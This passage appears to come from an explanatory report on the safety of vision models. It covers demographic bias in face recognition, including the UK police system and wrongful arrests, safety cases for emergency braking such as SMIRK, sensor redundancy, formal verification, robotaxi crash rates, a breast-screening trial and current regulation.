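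The extra request led to false alerts in three of 24 cases that had no second finding. In a clinic with 1,000 scans, ten of which show a critical finding outside the question, that rate would produce about 124 false alerts and at most ten real ones. None of the three reported a nonexistent emergency, so a doctor could probably dismiss them quickly. With so few cases, the actual false-alert rate could be from about 3% to 32%. Even so, one extra request per scan takes few resources, and it is the most promising of these remedies for omissions.

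**Pairing a VLM with a conventional detector** combines open vocabulary with speed. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in the second a VLM might take to answer. A conventional detector can check every frame for pedestrians and vehicles, while the VLM checks less often for things the detector has no class for. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, in which a VLM proposes a rough path and a faster conventional planner refines it. On recorded drives, the combination planned paths closer to the human driver's than the VLM did alone. That comparison doesn't show how the system would handle rare hazards, and its VLM is well behind current ones.

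How much a VLM helps a detector depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians and the VLM misses 10%. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same 0.5% of pedestrians. If the VLM also misses half of the people the detector misses, perhaps because they are wearing dark clothes at night, the figure is 2.5%. Such overlap is more likely if the models share an image encoder, and an attack on that encoder could affect both at once.

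Designers must also decide what the car does when the models disagree. If it brakes whenever either model reports a person, it catches the most pedestrians but also brakes for every person the VLM falsely reports. If it brakes only when both models report a person, it avoids most of those false alarms but fails to brake for anyone that either model misses, which in this example is at least 10% of pedestrians. A reasonable compromise is to let the detector trigger emergency braking on its own and to have the VLM's warnings slow the car until another sensor confirms or rules out the hazard.

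## Do vision models fail some people more often than others?

If one pedestrian in 16 is a child, a pedestrian detector that misses 5% of people could be missing 4% of adults and 20% of children. Researchers have found gaps like this in several uses of vision models. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task, the model and the year of the test.

### Guessing gender and matching faces

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the companies had updated their software.

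| Company | Error, lighter-skinned men, first test | Error, darker-skinned women, first test | Error, darker-skinned women, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits, points out that the gaps were larger for combinations of gender and skin tone than for either alone. The re-test also covered Amazon, which the first study had not named, and its program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Public testing therefore seems to have pushed the named companies to improve, but perhaps only on what the test measured. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft's and Amazon's programs had small gaps in guessing gender but gaps of about 29 percentage points in guessing age. Microsoft withdrew both functions from its general face service in 2022, so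 its figures are now historical.

Face recognition, unlike guessing gender, compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two pictures of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, and reported in 2019 that most performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, stresses in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that six suppliers' search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives. Because results vary by algorithm,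 a buyer needs those for the exact version on offer.

NIST still tests new algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics*, with a table updated in March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. It then compares false match rates across groups defined by age, sex and region of birth. The people in each pair share all three characteristics, which makes the test harder than comparing random strangers.

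### Household objects, pedestrians and X-rays

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six object-recognition systems on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. The systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate in the poorest homes than in the richest. Some items, such as dish soap, look different from home to home, and others appear in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compared images of each type of object from low- and high-income homes. Sofas differed most in colour and texture, and kitchen sinks differed most in shape, pose and background.

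Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 100 models on photographs from around the world and found that the gap in accuracy between regions had more than tripled from the earliest models to the best.

For pedestrians, the evidence is stronger for age than for skin tone. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Xinyue Li and colleagues, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Children are smaller and fill fewer pixels, which may explain part of the gap. An early version of the paper also reported a gap of 7.5 points by skin tone, while the later version emphasised age. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found detectors about five points less accurate on darker-skinned pedestrians, and neither dark scenes nor people being partly hidden explained the difference. Both groups tested research detectors,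 so their results don't show how often a current production car misses a child.

In medicine, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays, about 707,000 images in all. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a recorded abnormality whom the model classified as healthy. The rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that labelling errors and differences in the mix of patients could produce such gaps, so the results do not prove that the models add bias. In 2025, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found the pattern in newer medical vision-language models, which missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did.

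### Four causes

Groups with few examples in the training data, like other rare cases, have little influence on what a model learns. NIST lists such under-representation as one possible cause of false matches. Its 2019 results fit this, since some algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap in false matches between Asian and white faces.

If a camera sets its exposure by a bright background, a dark-skinned face may occupy only a few of the 256 brightness levels and lose the detail that distinguishes it. Too much light does the same to pale faces. According to NIST, poor photographs mostly cause false non-matches, whereas false matches between similar faces occur even in excellent pictures. Better cameras therefore won't fix false matches, which are the errors that lead to wrongful arrests.

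**Biased labels.** Suppose 100 patients in one group have a disease, but their doctors recorded it in only 80. A model that reproduces the records perfectly misses the other 20, but it scores 100% in testing if the test labels come from the same records. More data labeled the same way would not help.

A face-recognition search reports a match if the similarity score passes a threshold, and using the same threshold for everyone can produce more false matches for some groups than for others. Suppose that when the person in a photograph isn't in the database, the highest-scoring stranger averages 300 points for group A and 376 for group B, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. A threshold of 609 is 3.09 standard deviations above A's average but only 2.33 above B's, so these searches produce a false match 0.1% of the time for A and 1% for B. A difference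 of less than one standard deviation in average scores makes false matches ten times as common for B.

Suppose also that true matches average 800 points in both groups, with a standard deviation of 80. The table shows three ways to set the threshold and the resulting false matches per 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

| Threshold | False matches, A | False matches, B | True matches found, A | True matches found, B |
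|---|---|---|---|---|
| 609 for both | 10 | 100 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 685 for both | 0.6 | 10 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 609 for A, 685 for B | 10 | 10 | 99.2% | 92.5% |

Raising the shared threshold prevents 90 false matches in group B, but the ratio between the groups grows from 10 to about 17. Separate thresholds equalise false matches, but the search then misses more of the people in group B who are in the database.

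### The British police system

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured its accuracy on 401 volunteers, using a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers from six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

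| Threshold | False matches: white | Asian | Black | Black women only | True matches found: white | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% | 86.9% |

At a match threshold of 0.75, false matches were ten times as frequent for Black people as for white people. At 0.80 the ratio was well over 100, but it is very imprecise because the figure for white people appears to be based on a single false match. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but a gap in true match rates between groups had appeared. Among Black people, the false match rate at 0.80 was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

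The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of these candidates, although they made up about 1% of arrests. White men would be 29% of the candidates, compared with 69% of arrests.

Police chiefs knew about the bias before the public did. They learned of it in September 2024 and raised the match threshold that autumn, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs soon reversed the change. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about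 the bias until late November 2025.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, would not disclose the current threshold. But its *Summary* (2025) reports a true match rate of over 99% at the police setting. In the laboratory's test, reaching that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are clear. Real searches use a gallery 100 times as large as the test's and often poorer images, so the actual rates are probably different.

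The planned replacement, from the company Idemia, did much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which every search gave the right answer for every group. But the test included only 60 Black women, so by the 3/n rule, up to about 5% of Black women could still trigger false matches under the same conditions.

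### Two arrests

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police held him for nearly ten hours after the software wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage. In the laboratory test at a threshold of 0.80, 5.3% of searches for Asian men produced a false match, compared with none for white men, but a single arrest can't show that this gap caused the error.

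The police also made an error after the match. Thames Valley Police said that officers had compared the images by eye as well, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor (Gould, 2026), lists other facts that should have raised doubts, such as the distance and a custody photograph more than four years old. Comparing faces is a weak check here because the search has already selected people who look like the suspect. If one stranger in 100,000 looks similar enough to fool an officer, a database of 19 million photographs contains about 190 such people. Evidence of where the person was that day avoids this problem because it does not depend on appearance.

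Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after a face search linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched with the photograph on a fake identity card, and the software returned her social-media picture as a possible match. Even a correct match would have been weak evidence, because the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it. Fargo detectives then wrongly assumed that the bank's surveillance pictures had also been run through the software. Bank records placed her in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Part of her detention was also for unrelated probation violations, and no court has yet ruled on her lawsuit.

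CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests blamed on facial recognition in the United States in recent years. Most of the people wrongly identified there have been Black, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because police forces rarely record how many searches lead to a wrong suspect. The British policing inspectorate reported in November 2026 that it could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests (Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*).

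### Closing the gaps

**More balanced data** is the best remedy when too few examples caused the gap, because it can help one group without harming another. Newer algorithms also help. The UK was using an old version of Cognitec's software, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear improvements in the company's later entries to NIST's test. But in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that X-ray models corrected at one hospital often did not stay fair at others.

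Group thresholds, which set a separate decision cutoff for each group, take little effort to apply, and *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends them to combinations such as age and sex. To use them, the software must know which group a person belongs to. A hospital usually has this information in the patient's record, but the police often have only a picture of an unknown person, so the software would have to guess the person's ethnicity. Treating suspects differently by race also raises legal objections.

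**Limits on use** reduce the harm from a false match, whatever its cause. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed and held that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. But such rules help only if officers follow them, and inspectors found that some British investigators didn't know they already had to corroborate matches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that 22 forces had sent in incomplete audit returns or none. The UK government plans a new law and a regulator that can pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

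#### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-served group gets worse results. Suppose an X-ray model misses 5% of disease cases in group A and 15% in group B. One correction makes it miss 15% in both groups, and another makes it miss 4% in group A and 10% in group B. If only the gap is measured, the first correction scores better even though it helps neither group.

Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many fairness methods for image classifiers lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-served one. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) claims to narrow gaps between groups while keeping competitive accuracy, but those results don't show that the worst-served group gained. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that developers should set a minimum level of performance for every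 group instead of requiring equal performance. Worst-group training has a similar aim.

The argument is convincing for diagnosis, where making group A's results worse does nothing for group B. It is weaker for policing, because a false match puts someone under suspicion, and the state has a duty to share that burden fairly. Raising the British threshold also did more than level down, because it protected the groups with the most false matches, but investigators and victims of crime lost true leads as well as false ones. To choose a threshold, a police force needs to know more than the size of the gap between groups. It needs both error rates for each group at each threshold, which the laboratory published, and a public decision about how many lost true leads are acceptable for one fewer innocent suspect.

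## How is a vision system shown to be safe enough to use?

A car maker or hospital that wants to use a vision model has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it often has to convince a regulator too. A high test score isn't enough, because the images may change, the test may lack rare cases, and another part of the system may mishandle a correct answer. Engineers therefore combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

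### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

In conventional software for automatic braking, a designer decides how the car should respond to each combination of distance and speed, and reviewers can check the code against those decisions before the car goes on sale. Lohn points out that a learned system makes such decisions only in use, after testing. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, so a reviewer can't tell from reading it whether the model detects people in wheelchairs.

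The larger problem is specifying what the system must recognize. An engineer can require brakes to engage within 100 milliseconds, but nobody can write a rule about pixels that covers every pedestrian, including a child in a costume or a man carrying a sofa.

Car makers follow ISO 26262, a standard for faults in electronics and software. Under it, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. Together, the three ratings set a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. But a car can meet the standard and still be dangerous, because its detector can miss a person in an unusual coat as a result of its training, without any fault in the electronics or software.

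An alternative is to license a model as states license drivers, with a test and a period of supervision. Lohn considers this promising, though not for the near future. Every car in a fleet running the same weights has the same blind spots, which is rarely true of human drivers. But testers have only one model to examine, so they can test it far more thoroughly than they could test each human driver.

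### Building a safety case for an emergency-braking camera

Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence and a chain of arguments. For example, the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians may depend on the claim that its camera finds them within 80 metres, which depends on test results, and an assessor can challenge any step in this argument.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the argument for a learned component into six stages:

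1. Define what the component does and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn those hazards into safety requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in training.
5. Have the model tested on data that played no part in its development.
6. Install it in the whole system and test that.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case built this way, including all 34 documents and other items that the method requires. SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A camera model then identifies whether the object is a pedestrian, and a second network, part of what the developers call a safety cage, rejects images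 unlike those in the training set. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all these checks.

**Operating conditions.** SMIRK is meant for a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian may be present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. These narrow conditions keep the safety argument manageable, but few real journeys would stay within them.

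**Hazards.** Borg and colleagues judge that SMIRK could kill someone either by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something harmless. They rate the driver's control as high when SMIRK misses a pedestrian, since the driver can still brake, and very low when it brakes needlessly. The first rating is generous, because emergency braking exists for drivers who haven't noticed the pedestrian. Still, a miss leaves the driver in much the same position as having no assistance system, while needless braking creates a new danger. This reasoning fails for a driverless car, where nobody else can brake.

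A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, so most of the requirements apply within 80 metres. One is that the model must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy. The developers took that figure from a worked example in AMLAS and then checked it in simulation, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

The image data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, the images had to show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and no labelled box could be more than 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the person. The simulator produced 4,928 pedestrian scenarios by varying the speed, direction and position of eight human figures. All the simulated children were boys and all the road workers were men, which limited how balanced the data could be.

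Engineers from a company that had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images of figures and shapes that were not in the training set.

| Requirement | Camera model alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 1 false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m | 2.1 | 0.15 |
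| At most 1% of five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the safety cage met every requirement. But they compared the last result with a limit of 3%, while their written requirement allows only 1%. Under the written limits, neither version meets every requirement. Outsiders can notice this discrepancy only because the developers published the whole safety case.

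The cage removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. Of the added misses, 2,546 were images of the male road worker. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the adult woman's barely changed. No road worker appeared in the training images, so the cage probably classed his clothes as unlike the training data. The average miss rate of 3.2% does not show that nearly all the added misses were of a person whose job puts him in the road.

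The developers also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape in 13 scenarios or in 13 slightly altered versions of them. By the 3/n rule, however, 26 trials without false braking can't rule out a false-braking rate of about 11%.

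**Monitoring and remaining risk.** SMIRK switches off its check for unfamiliar images when an object is within 10 metres, because the check's results were unreliable at that range. It also keeps ignoring any object it has rejected, so a single false alarm could stop it from braking for a real person, although this did not happen in the 25 scenarios. The safety case does not cover night, other traffic, real cameras, or people sitting or lying on the road.

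A manufacturer would have to keep such a case up to date. Hodge and colleagues say that a system in use must log any breach of its safety requirements, and that its developers need a plan for responding. If the logs showed far more pedestrians at dusk than the case assumed, the manufacturer might limit the system to daytime until it had new test results.

### Three standards for automated vehicles

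ISO 26262 leaves out dangers from systems that work as designed, and newer documents cover them:

- **ISO 21448**, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise because a function is inadequate for the situation. Developers must identify conditions that trigger those hazards, such as low sun, and test the dangerous scenarios they know about. They must also search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is low enough. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.
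- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the model, controls on data throughout their use, testing, monitoring after release and an argument that ties these together.
- **UL 4600**, first published in 2020, applies to products that operate without human supervision. Developers must write a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance, and respond to long lists of topics that people tend to overlook. They must also have the case independently assessed and track measures of safety in use.

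None of the three sets an acceptable number of missed pedestrians. A developer can follow the process carefully and still allow too many, so it matters a lot whether the assessor is independent and willing to reject the safety argument.

### Fallback and the value of a second sensor

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe action that doesn't depend on the part that has failed. A car whose only cameras have lost their view can't use them to find a safe place to stop. Lohn notes that alarms become less useful as automation increases, because there may be no driver to take over. The car could rely more on radar or lidar, but it would then have fewer sources of information.

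How much a second sensor helps depends on whether both fail for the same reason. Suppose each sensor misses a share *p* of objects, and a share β of those misses has a cause that affects both sensors. If the other misses are independent, the probability that both sensors miss an object is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the result changes enormously with β:

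| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If two sensors each miss one object in a thousand, and a tenth of those misses share a cause, both will miss the same object about a hundred times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. Engineers gain more by removing the common cause, for instance by using sensors that work in different ways or separating their power supplies and software.

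The table assumes that the car brakes if either sensor reports an object, but SMIRK brakes only if both its radar and its camera report one. If each sensor independently missed 1 in 1,000 people, SMIRK would miss about 1 in 500, so the second sensor helps prevent needless braking but doesn't reduce the number of people missed.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Supporters of Tesla's camera-only approach argue that people drive by sight, that cameras are cheap enough for every car, and that adding other types of sensor means software must resolve conflicts between them. Mao and colleagues add that image-only systems don't need maps and adapt more easily to new roads, but say that these systems have a greater need for well-calibrated predictions of their own safety.

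The main argument against relying on cameras alone is that the same conditions, such as low sun or fog, can affect every camera facing the same way. If half of the cameras' misses share a cause, adding a second camera only halves the miss rate. Radar works in fog and darkness, and lidar supplies its own light. Radar lacks detail and heavy rain affects lidar's laser pulses, but both sensors share fewer weaknesses with a camera than a second camera would.

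More sensors don't guarantee safety. Uber's test car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its software discarded what they had recorded about Elaine Herzberg's movement. A camera-only car could be safe enough if it drove only in good visibility and could reliably tell when its view had become poor. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system can reliably detect poor visibility, so for now the case for a second type of sensor is stronger in glare, fog and darkness.

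Crash statistics can't yet settle the dispute over how much radar and lidar add to the safety of cars that already have cameras. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage for their highly automated cars. Waymo's cars use all three sensors, but Waymo also relies on detailed maps, limited service areas and remote staff, so its record doesn't show how much the radar and lidar contribute.

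### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. For image networks, the aim is usually to prove that no small change to one particular image can alter the network's answer.

A verifier passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is 2*a* − *b*, where pixel *a* can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel *b* from 0.1 to 0.3. The score must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If any positive score means "pedestrian", the answer can't change.

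In a deep network, the ranges soon become too wide. If two units both output *a* and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but a verifier that treats the units separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. It can tighten the ranges by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each unit is on or off, but thirty units whose state is uncertain can create more than a billion cases.

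Current tools can prove such claims for networks with millions of weights, and an annual competition has included VGG16, which has 138 million. Proofs for networks that large work only for very small changes to the image. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights and takes images with more than a million values. Borg and colleagues relied on testing, which they considered much more mature for such networks.

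Proving that a whole car will stay safe is harder still. Mao and colleagues explain that the proof requires equations for the vehicle's movement and a detailed model of how each situation would look to the camera. Katz and colleagues (2022) verified an image-based controller for a taxiing aircraft by replacing the camera with a small image generator that produced pictures of only 128 pixels. Their guarantee covers only the generator's pictures, which may differ from real ones. No current method can prove that a detector will find every pedestrian, because a proof needs a precise definition of a pedestrian and nobody can write one.

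### Robotaxi crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
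| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

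The figure for serious crashes is less certain because it is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. The true reduction could plausibly be between about 85% and 99%. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time, so the count may miss some serious crashes. Three more would lower the estimated reduction to about 90%.

Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison between Waymo's death rate and the national one. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. *Data*, a 2026 news article about Waymo in Phoenix, describes one death in federal reports for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then struck him.

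#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, released the study by Teoh and colleagues as a preprint in July 2026. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that this was true of only 22%, even counting doubtful cases.

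Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

In the study, Waymo's cars were also struck from behind 40% less often than cars driven by humans, although chance could explain the difference. The study therefore provides no evidence that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them.

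Waymo's claimed reduction in injury crashes still depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the lower one. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its own count includes injuries that were never reported to the police.

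Some of the difference in injuries also has little to do with driving, because almost half of Waymo's cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver.

Even with these reservations, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the same cities, because two quite different methods led to the same conclusion. This evidence covers the whole driving system in places with almost no snow, and shows little about any vision model on its own. Waymo bases its claim that a version is safe enough on a safety case written before release, and uses crash rates afterward to check its decisions.

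### A randomised trial in breast screening

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers always leave some doubt about whether conditions were equal. A randomised trial removes most of that doubt. The best example for a vision model is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

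Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The number of readings fell by 44%.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher than without it.

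Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, and some may be harmless. Later screening rounds should help show which are which. The trial took place in one country with one company's software, and radiologists still read every mammogram. It is strong evidence for using the software in that setting, but it doesn't show that software could screen women without radiologists or that the same model would work as well on another clinic's machines.

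### Current rules

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many uses of face recognition. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow human oversight, achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after sale. An amending law delayed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The duties mostly don't apply directly to cars, because EU vehicle law covers them separately.

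**Medical devices in the United States.** A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change to a device that could significantly affect safety. For a device that uses AI, it can submit a plan for future changes along with the original application. The plan must describe the changes, the tests each must pass and the possible harms. For example, it might allow retraining for a new scanner if the model still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

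Such a plan doesn't cover a model that stays the same while its patients or scanners change. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 encourages manufacturers to monitor performance in use, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to detect such changes. But a clinic can't measure a fall in accuracy unless someone later establishes the correct diagnoses.

**Automated driving.** Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations approve each type of vehicle before sale. Regulation 157 already covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving more generally. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reporting from vehicles in use.

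American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a driverless system before it goes on the road, though some states require permits. NHTSA presses for recalls, and in 2024 it also issued a rule that sets a specific test for emergency braking. New cars must brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, in daylight and in the dark, and must pass two tests for needless braking. The rule as issued gives manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

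Companies must also report crashes that involve automated driving, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, which removes many trivial incidents from the data. Companies still have no national requirement to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly mileage figures for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately, so that researchers could calculate crash rates for every company, not only the one that volunteers its data.
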